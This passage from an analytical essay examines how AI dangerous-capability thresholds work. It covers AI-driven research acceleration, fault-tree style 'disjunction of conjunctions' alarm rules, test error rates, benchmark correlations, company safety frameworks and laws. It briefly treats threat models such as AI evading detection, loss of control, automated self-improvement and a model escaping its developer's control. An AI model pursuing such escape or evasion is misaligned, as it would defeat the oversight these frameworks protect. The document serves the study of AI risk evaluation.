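Erdil and Barnett's other argument is more damaging. They argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, since most of it is not pure reasoning. Researchers also have to act on their own initiative, work with images and other kinds of data, and keep track of a project for months. An AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs as well. If so, it would have those broad abilities by the time it could replace a researcher, rather than excelling at research first and using that skill to develop them.

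Chan and colleagues' reasons for expecting AI research to be automated early are a partial answer. AI companies don't have to automate nursing, plumbing or primary teaching first, and they have far more reason to automate their own jobs. But these reasons don't show that a system with one truly narrow capability could do AI research. A system that can plan experiments, write and repair software, judge evidence and keep working on a task for months has most of the skills of a good analyst or project manager. It might be very poor at manual work, but its skills would still be broad across work done on computers, much like those of the models that are best at hacking.

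A system with uneven abilities could more easily automate part of the research process than all of it. AI that is excellent at writing code and choosing experiments could speed up human researchers well before it could replace them. By 2026, companies had begun to measure this speedup.

### What the companies found in 2026

AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, says that some observers see such changes as a step towards full automation, while others see AI as one more useful software tool.

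Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its new model, Argon, to more compute and greater organisational investment.

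We can't infer much from the 88 percent of changes that needed a person without knowing how much the person did, which might be a week's work or a single sentence. If those changes took as long as ever and the rest took no time, coding would be only 1.14 times faster. If those changes instead took a quarter of the old time, coding would be about 4.5 times faster. Even then, a research project that used to be half coding would be only 1.6 times faster overall. AI could therefore write most of the code while the pace of progress barely changes.

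A month later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release. He didn't claim that the process ran without people.

The two statements are compatible. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in each new model, but the index would still rise steadily. The statements also cover slightly different periods, since three of the four models Kavukcuoglu was talking about came out after Argon. But these were variants that traded speed against depth, so the four releases in five weeks shouldn't be counted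 as separate generations. A published assessment is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

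Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public estimate relies on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes models from other companies. Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

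A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI was helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three stages:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both software and training compute. Growth in compute had not sped up, so software must have been improving two to three times as fast as before.
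2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the gain in software.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times. People are bad at judging how much a tool helps them, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

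If Cotra is roughly right, both camps can cite the result. Making skilled workers ten times as productive within a couple of years is extraordinary, but the pace of progress only doubled because chips and experiments didn't speed up too. The doubling also counts against Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate, which puts σ close to zero. At that value, no increase in labour could have doubled the pace unless experiments had grown to match. That remains possible, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

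Cotra expects the gains to produce further gains, and a simple extrapolation of her figures leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress can't confirm that, because a company that adopts a very good tool may double its pace once and then stay at the new level. A loop with r above 1 would instead keep accelerating even if the company stopped buying chips, but no company has done so. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.

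*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may be a poor guide to how much work AI takes over in practice, and proposes tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers, as more of the budget goes to machines and less to salaries.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the price of bread

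Mathematics is a useful test of whether a superhuman capability outside AI research can produce others, because AI is now so strong at it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 150 years, so the achievement is superhuman, though Alpöge guided the early part of the work.

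The economy shows no sign of such a success. In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour of work than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

These two facts don't settle the argument. The proof could not have affected the third-quarter figure, because the quarter ended on 30 September, seven weeks before the proof appeared. Even the figures for 2027 would be weak evidence, because mathematics can take decades to become useful. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines passing through it. CT scanning depends on the same mathematics, but doctors didn't scan the first patient until 1971. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize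 for the scanner, didn't know about Radon's paper and had to work out the mathematics again himself.

AI might shorten that kind of delay, because a model trained on research from many fields could identify that a hospital's problem was solved in 1917, but someone would still have to build the scanner.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis may be especially unlikely to have quick effects, because people who needed it had long assumed it was true. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that if the general version is true, a certain fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake, and this is now certain. But it won't change the software of programmers who need primes for encryption, because they have for decades used a random version of the test whose chance of error is too small to worry about.

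Proofs can have wide effects only if some important project is held up by a missing piece of mathematics. Somebody has to recognise this and state the problem precisely, and the answer must work at the problem sizes that come up in practice. Engineers then have to build the answer into something usable and persuade others to switch to it.

The Fourier transform comes closer to meeting these conditions. It breaks a signal into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners use it constantly. The standard method takes about n log n steps for a signal of n values. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that about n√(log n) steps are enough in a standard mathematical model, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026). For a million values, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the speedup is at most about 4.5-fold if both methods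 have the same constant factors, which these formulas leave out. The new method's const factors may well be larger, in which case the old method would remain faster for any signal a phone is likely to process. Even the full speedup would apply to only one part of what the phone does, so by Amdahl's law the phone as a whole would speed up by less.

Cryptanalysis already has such a path, and a short one, though it leads mainly to expense and exposure.

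AI that discovers better algorithms could also speed up AI research. Training a model consists largely of arithmetic, so a better algorithm can make training faster as soon as a company installs it. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that in 2025 discovered ways to reduce the training time of language models by 1 percent. If AI found an additional saving of that size every week, training would take about 40 percent less time after a year. But software improvements already double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, or roughly 3.5 percent a week, so a new discovery of that size every week would speed up that progress by a little over a quarter.

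## Writing a peak-based rule that does not misfire

Hacking skill, knowledge of viruses and mathematical talent each need to be combined with other things to have a large effect. A rule that triggers whenever one score is very high will therefore flag some systems that can do little harm. It may also miss a system that is good but not exceptional at everything an attack requires.

### Complete lists of requirements

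A better rule starts from threat models. For each one, the evaluator lists everything the harm requires, and the alarm sounds if a system meets every requirement on any one list. In 2010 the marketing researcher John Hauser and his colleagues called such rules "disjunctions of conjunctions" in work on how shoppers narrow down their choices. A shopper might consider any phone that is cheap and small, or any phone that has a good camera and long battery life.

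With two threat models of three requirements each, the rule is

alarm = (A₁ and A₂ and A₃) or (B₁ and B₂ and B₃)

Mackie's formula for the causes of a house fire has the same form, which engineers also use to work out how a machine could fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the method, in which an analyst starts with a disaster, such as the loss of a spacecraft, and works backwards to the events that could cause it. An "or" gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins events that must all happen. The smallest combinations that cause the disaster are called minimal cut sets, and they correspond to the lists in the rule. Some contain a single event that can cause the disaster alone, and a plain maximum treats every dangerous ability as if it were such an event.

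Here are two more imaginary systems, with invented thresholds.

| Threat model | Requirement | Level needed | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid attack | Exploiting software flaws | 70 | 98 | 72 |
| Power grid attack | Running long operations | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| Power grid attack | Avoiding detection | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Engineered outbreak | Expert biological judgement | 80 | 40 | 60 |
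| Engineered outbreak | Laboratory work | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Engineered outbreak | Obtaining materials | 50 | 15 | 30 |

A rule that flags any system whose highest score reaches 90 would flag System C and clear System D, and both results are wrong. System C can break into almost anything, but it loses track of what it is doing in long operations, and defenders soon notice it. System D has no score above 72, yet it meets all three requirements for attacking the grid.

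An evaluator can also calculate how close a system is to setting off the alarm. For each threat model, take the requirement on which the system falls furthest short, or clears the threshold by least. Then take the best result across the threat models:

margin = maximum over threat models of [minimum over requirements of (level − level needed)]

System C scores poorly on avoiding detection, so its margin is −30. System D's margin is +2. Whether the alarm sounds depends only on the margin's sign. The margin's size is meaningful only if the scales are comparable, which was MacCrimmon's objection.

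The AI doesn't have to meet every requirement itself. Suppose a criminal group already knows how to run long operations and avoid detection. Exploiting flaws is then the only requirement left on the grid list, and System C meets it easily. Each requirement is therefore a small "or" of its own:

requirement met = the AI reaches the level, or a person supplies it, or a tool supplies it

The same system can be harmless with one user and dangerous with another. A plain peak-based rule works well when people or tools can supply all but one item on a list. For a trained biologist with a laboratory and materials, the only item left on the outbreak list is expert judgement, and neither system reaches 80 on that item.

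This formula is only an approximation, because people don't always get the best out of a model. In the written biology tests described earlier, novices using AI often scored lower than the AI did alone. The opposite error is also possible, because a person and an AI system might reach the level together even if each falls short of it alone.

Fault trees also help show which requirement matters most. One measure in NASA's handbook is how much the probability of disaster would rise if an event were certain to happen. Suppose a harm has three independent requirements, present 50, 50 and 2 percent of the time, so all three are present 0.5 percent of the time. An AI system that always supplies one of the common requirements doubles this to 1 percent, but one that always supplies the rare requirement raises it to 25 percent. The second system could score much lower on a benchmark. Defenders can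 also look for a requirement that appears on every list, since blocking it would stop every attack in the tree.

The main weakness of the method is that somebody has to think of the lists. NASA warns that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. People may also misjudge what a machine needs. The Go programs, for example, became the best in the world without a skill every good player has. If an analyst wrongly puts laboratory skill on every biological list, the method will not flag a system that has found a way to do without it.

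A plain peak-based rule is less vulnerable to this mistake because it doesn't depend on a theory about which abilities go together. It also makes a good first screen. An AI that helps complete a list must reach the required level on at least one item, so a screen that flags any system reaching one of those levels will catch every system the full rule would catch. In the table, it flags both C and D, since both reach 70 for exploiting flaws. Examiners can then check the rest of the list.

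### Ten tests and one unlucky result

Every test score depends partly on luck, such as which questions happen to be on the test. Suppose a harmless system takes ten tests, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm. Then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

Doctors face the same problem when they combine several tests for a disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the general formulas for independent tests. If one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, the chance of correctly clearing a healthy person is the product of each test's chance of doing so, so each extra test makes a false alarm more likely. If every result has to be positive, the chance of detecting the disease is the product of each test's chance of detecting it, so each extra test makes a missed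 case more likely.

Luck also makes the highest of several scores too high on average, especially when the true levels are similar. System B from the opening example has a true level of 60 in all four domains. If luck typically moves each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), System B's highest measured score will average about 65, or about 68 with ten domains instead of four. System A has a true level of 95 in one domain and no more than 40 elsewhere, so luck almost never changes which score is highest, and its measured peak will be right on average.

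Public leaderboards have the same bias, but it affects the top score among many models on one benchmark rather than one model's top score across several abilities. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when it had scores for 173 models. Two models shared first place with 79.2 percent, which the paper estimates was about 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

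To estimate the excess, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. They checked the method by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

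A safety evaluator could use a similar split, finding a model's strongest domain with half of the questions and measuring its level with the rest. This removes the bias but makes the final score noisier, because it uses fewer questions. Adding questions reduces the noise and, if there is no split, also the bias, which roughly halves when the number of questions quadruples.

Evaluators can reduce false alarms by setting stricter thresholds or testing again. Suppose each of the ten tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting a dangerous ability when the system has one, and that random variation in scores follows a bell curve. The options then compare as follows.

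| Procedure | Chance of a false alarm for a harmless system | Chance of detecting a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Run each test once | 40% | 80% |
| Run each test once, with stricter thresholds | 5% | 47% |
| Repeat any positive test and require a second positive | 2.5% | 64% |
| Run every test twice, average the scores, and use stricter thresholds | 5% | 83% |

Stricter thresholds require no extra testing but miss more than half of the dangers. Repeating only the positive tests adds little testing, since a harmless system needs on average only one repeat for every two full rounds, but it gives a dangerous system two chances to score low by luck. Running every test twice is the only option in the table that improves on the single run in both columns, but it doubles the amount of testing.

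These figures assume that the second run is independent of the first. If a model scored well because it had seen the questions in training, it will score well again on the same questions. Repetition also doesn't correct a score that is consistently too low. An evaluator who tests only the ordinary version of a model could run a persuasion test a hundred times and still miss abilities that extra training would bring out.

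Requiring combinations of results can also help. Böttcher and colleagues examined three rapid tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. The Siemens test had a median detection rate of 68.7 percent and no false alarms. The Abbott and Innova tests had detection rates of 74.8 and 68.1 percent, with false-alarm rates of 0.3 and 1 percent. One of the efficient rules they found was a disjunction of conjunctions:

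positive = (Abbott and Innova) or Siemens

If the tests are independent, this rule detects 84.6 percent of infections, with about 3 false alarms per 100,000 healthy people. Accepting any single positive result would detect 97.5 percent, but with about 1,300 false alarms per 100,000, which could still be worthwhile in an epidemic. Such a disjunctive rule is workable when every test very rarely gives a false alarm, but it becomes a nuisance with ten tests that each have a 5 percent error rate.

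### When one score predicts the rest

A peak-based rule differs from an average only to the extent that abilities can vary separately, and on public benchmarks they mostly rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard on which 96 versions of AI models had scores for all twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. All the correlations were positive, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40 to 60 percent for human mental tests.

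Other collections of scores give similar results. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as strong across categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within them. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

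A peak-based rule might flag every model that ranks in the top 5 percent in at least one of ten domains. If the domains were perfectly correlated, the same 5 percent of models would lead in all of them, and the rule would flag only those. If the domains were unrelated, it would flag 40 percent of models. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of domains, it would flag about 15 percent. So even at the correlations in Zhu's data, most of the models it flagged would not lead in every domain.

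The same thing happens when schools choose pupils for advanced classes and the pupils' abilities vary separately. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compared "and", "or" and "mean" rules. The "or" rule selected far more pupils than the "and" rule, with more varied abilities. An AI alarm that might be set off by hacking, biology or persuasion also needs different responses, depending on which capability triggered it.

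Benchmark correlations probably exaggerate how closely abilities are linked among models of the same age. GPT-2, from 2019, scores below any recent model on nearly every test, and including models that far apart in age raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the data are also consistent with no fall. Zhu cites an earlier study of open models in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. At a correlation of 0.48, two benchmarks would disagree about which of two models is better roughly a third of the time.

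The links between capabilities may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024. The figure was 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models specialised for reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

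It also matters why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, so improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. The essay also finds a second, weaker pattern in the scores, typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which combines strength at carrying out tasks on a computer with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. This is slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks.

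Under the second explanation, the correlations depend on what developers choose to build. Someone who wants a system for a single harmful purpose has no reason to make it good at anything else. The drug-discovery software that proposed thousands of poisons would have scored zero on an office-work benchmark, and AlphaFold can't take most of these tests. Average scores for chatbots can't be used to judge systems like these, and a peak-based rule is most useful for them.

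High correlations between subjects don't mean that a model is equally good at all of them, either. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 in mathematics and 30, 32 and 34 in planning. The correlation is perfect because the scores rise together, but every model is far better at mathematics. An evaluator who waits for the average to reach 90 will notice the mathematical ability much too late. The average can still serve as a warning if the evaluator knows that an average of 62 goes with a mathematics score of 92, for as long as that pattern holds.

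The pattern can fail when one ability lags behind. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better than an older model at hacking challenges but barely better at evasion. Someone relying on general progress would have expected evasion to improve too, while someone relying on the peak would have ignored it. Listing evasion as a separate requirement would have shown that this part of the threat had hardly changed. It would also give the earliest warning when evasion does improve, because the other requirements might already be met.

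Zhu found a similar limit to relying on one number. A single index explained 77 percent of the variation in scores on economic benchmarks that Zhu had left out of the index, and a model with three factors explained 81 percent. This small gain disappeared with some prediction methods. One number is nearly good enough for a company buying a general assistant, but the remaining fifth or so of the variation could include the kind of unusual strength that a safety evaluator is looking for.

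### What each mistake costs

No choice of threshold eliminates both missed dangers and false alarms, so the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Kohli and Jedidi make this point about diagnosing breast cancer, where missing a malignant tumour is clearly the costlier error. Let M be the cost of missing a danger, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that a system which has set off the alarm is really dangerous. Acting on the alarm is worthwhile if

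p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting makes sense even when p, the probability that the danger is real, is just over 1 percent.

The value of p depends on how common dangerous systems are as well as on the tests. Suppose 5 of 100 systems have one dangerous ability each, and an evaluator runs each of the ten tests once on every system. About 38 of the 95 harmless systems set off an alarm, and the tests detect 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, so only about one alarm in ten is genuine. If the evaluator repeats every positive test and requires a second positive, there are only 2 or 3 false alarms, but the expected number of missed dangerous systems rises from 1 to 1.8. Repeating the tests therefore prevents about 36 false alarms but misses 0.8 more dangerous systems, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous system is less than about 45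 times as bad as a false alarm.

For a threat that could kill ten million people, the ratio seems certain to exceed 45 if a false alarm means a week of extra work. The ratio falls if every alarm keeps a useful model off the market for a year. Withholding a model can also reduce safety, as it would have if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the organisations that used it to find flaws in their own software. People who see nine false alarms for every genuine one may stop taking the alarm seriously, which would raise the number of missed dangers again.

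The response to an alarm can therefore matter as much as its threshold. One high score is enough reason to rerun the tests and check the other requirements in the threat model, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. Before withholding a model for months, a developer should have evidence that the model and its likely users can together meet every requirement on at least one list.

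## Where company frameworks and laws use peaks, and where they use breadth

The largest AI companies already have rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection, and under most of these rules one dangerous ability is enough. A company's frontier safety framework lists dangerous abilities in advance, along with what the company will do when a model has one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. Laws more often begin with breadth or size, so a model's dangerous abilities matter legally only if the model is general or very expensive to train.

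### One threshold is enough

Under OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, the company rated each model in four areas and used the highest rating as the model's overall rating. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and autonomy, but medium for persuasion, so the model's overall risk rating was medium.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the overall rating, but a single capability can still trigger safeguards. The framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" needs them during development too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise sets separate "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks,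 harmful manipulation and AI research, and under both frameworks weakness in one area doesn't offset strength in another.

Companies disagree about which capabilities to list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 and now handles it through other policies, while DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months later. Only listed capabilities can trigger a disjunctive rule, so the choice of domains matters as much as the thresholds.

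Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

1. The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
2. It could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
3. People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for pursuing goals on its own and for deception.
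4. It could do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of AI's own contribution.

As with the lists of requirements for each threat, meeting any one threshold is enough, but every part of it must be met. The third threshold has several parts, and two of them, reliance and access, are not abilities, so a very deceptive model that nobody used for anything important would not meet it.

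Cyber offence is missing from the four, although it is the domain with the best evidence of real break-ins. Anthropic does restrict its models' cyber abilities, but by other means. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company extended its cyber safeguards to a model in its mid-range Sonnet line for the first time. Sonnet 5.5 had beaten Anthropic's flagship on a programming test, so its place in the product range was a poor guide to its abilities.

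### Two biology thresholds and two models

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, assume different users. The CB-1 user has perhaps an undergraduate science degree and needs help with almost everything. The CB-2 user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which lacks only one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. At CB-2, people therefore supply everything needed except the scarcest expertise, which the AI has to provide.

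Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 matched or beat the company's strongest earlier models on many tests. But it still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to stand in for a rare expert. It was also far from replacing the company's researchers. It still required biological safeguards because it had reached CB-1.

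Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for difficult scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus project said they could not have finished it in the 16 hours available without AI. Yet no team's report, with this or any earlier model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers only loosely relevant to the work and overestimated how new its ideas were.

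The model was extraordinarily fast at reading and analysis but poor at judging which ideas would work, and that judgement is much of an expert's value. Anthropic therefore applied a conjunctive rule within the domain, under which the model's poor judgement disqualified it despite its speed. Looking only at the model's average or peak performance would have hidden this pattern.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of testing will give advance warning of a sudden jump. He also complains that nobody has said what result would have changed the decision. That complaint is fair, because "can replace a world-leading specialist" describes the danger well but leaves a lot to the judgement of the company selling the model, which can also revise the description. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 and said it did so to track the threat better.

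The safeguards also don't match the thresholds exactly. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5, which cover more than CB-1 requires. It had found that these protections blocked too much harmless work. In August it changed them so that Fable 5 blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, though it still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

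Developers can also give different users different access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can get Mythos, which has fewer. This makes a disjunctive rule, which any one capability can trigger, much easier to follow, because the developer can respond to one alarming score by restricting one kind of use and still sell the model for others.

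### "Or" for danger means "and" for safety

If a model needs safeguards when it crosses any one of several thresholds, it can go without them only if it crosses none. One reliable test result can show that a model is dangerous in some respect, but showing that it is safe requires evidence on every threshold. If a developer is 95 percent sure that a model is below each of four thresholds, and the four judgements are independent, the developer can be only about 81 percent sure that it is below all of them.

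Most frontier models are now above at least one threshold, so in practice a developer has to satisfy a slightly longer rule:

acceptable = for every threshold, the model is below it or the safeguards for it are good enough

Strong biological safeguards don't make up for weak security against theft, any more than poor hacking skills make up for expertise in virology.

As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold the company used at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

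In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the research threshold. In a filing on 10 November, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both could be true because the assessment was about one model, while the filing was about the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build next.

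The policy allows for this, since the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one. If a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

Mowshowitz rejects the judgement about Mythos 5.2, because METR had just estimated that Anthropic's progress was already about 1.9 times as fast as before. The dispute shows a limit of applying peak-based rules to one model at a time. A loop in which models help build their successors happens across a whole company, so nobody can tell from a single model's score when it began.

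### Three capabilities instead of AGI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue for basing national policy on particular capabilities. They think governments should watch for AI that can carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, has expert-level skill in virology, or can do AI research by itself. They consider "AGI" too vague to be a useful threshold.

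Their argument is partly about timing, since a government that waited for AGI might act only after a less general system had helped terrorists make a virus. The three capabilities also call for different responses. Hacking and virology matter mainly because they could spread to terrorists and small hostile states, which is a reason to control access. Automated AI research matters because one country might gain an overwhelming lead or lose control of what it built.

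These writers especially want clear thresholds because they expect rival states to enforce them. They argue that if one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat can keep the peace only if each side knows what would provoke an attack. If the threshold were AGI, a dispute over whether a rival's model qualified could start a war.

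The three capabilities still leave out several narrow "superweapons" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. AI that could find submarines in the open ocean, or locate every mobile missile launcher, might destroy a country's confidence that it could strike back after a nuclear attack. Such a system would need no skill at virology, hacking or AI research. It may be the best example of a single capability that could upset world politics with little other help, because the navy and missiles needed to exploit it already exist. But an attacking country would have to trust the system with its survival, since one missed submarine could be enough to retaliate.

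*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and says a country that had it alone could speed up every kind of military innovation. The paper's greatest concern is therefore about breadth, although it uses peaks to decide when concern should start.

### Laws that check for breadth first

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

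A superhuman specialist doesn't meet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if training them took a great deal of computing. Their examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and simulating the weather. A model that could only design viruses would also fall outside these rules, however good it was. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than training compute, such as test results, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

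The Act does regulate some specialised systems according to their use. For instance, software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure can count as "high-risk" whatever else it can do. This approach works well when the danger comes from an employer or power company using the system openly, but less well against someone who uses a virus-design model in secret.

Once a model meets the EU AI Act's tests for generality and systemic risk, any one of several risks is enough to matter under European policy. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four for developers to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

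California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure. It applies to "frontier models", which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For these models, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

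- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision,
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The whole rule is therefore

covered = general and above 10²⁶ and (weapons or unsupervised crime or escape)

The part in brackets is a peak-based rule. The conditions in front of it decide which models it applies to.

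President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

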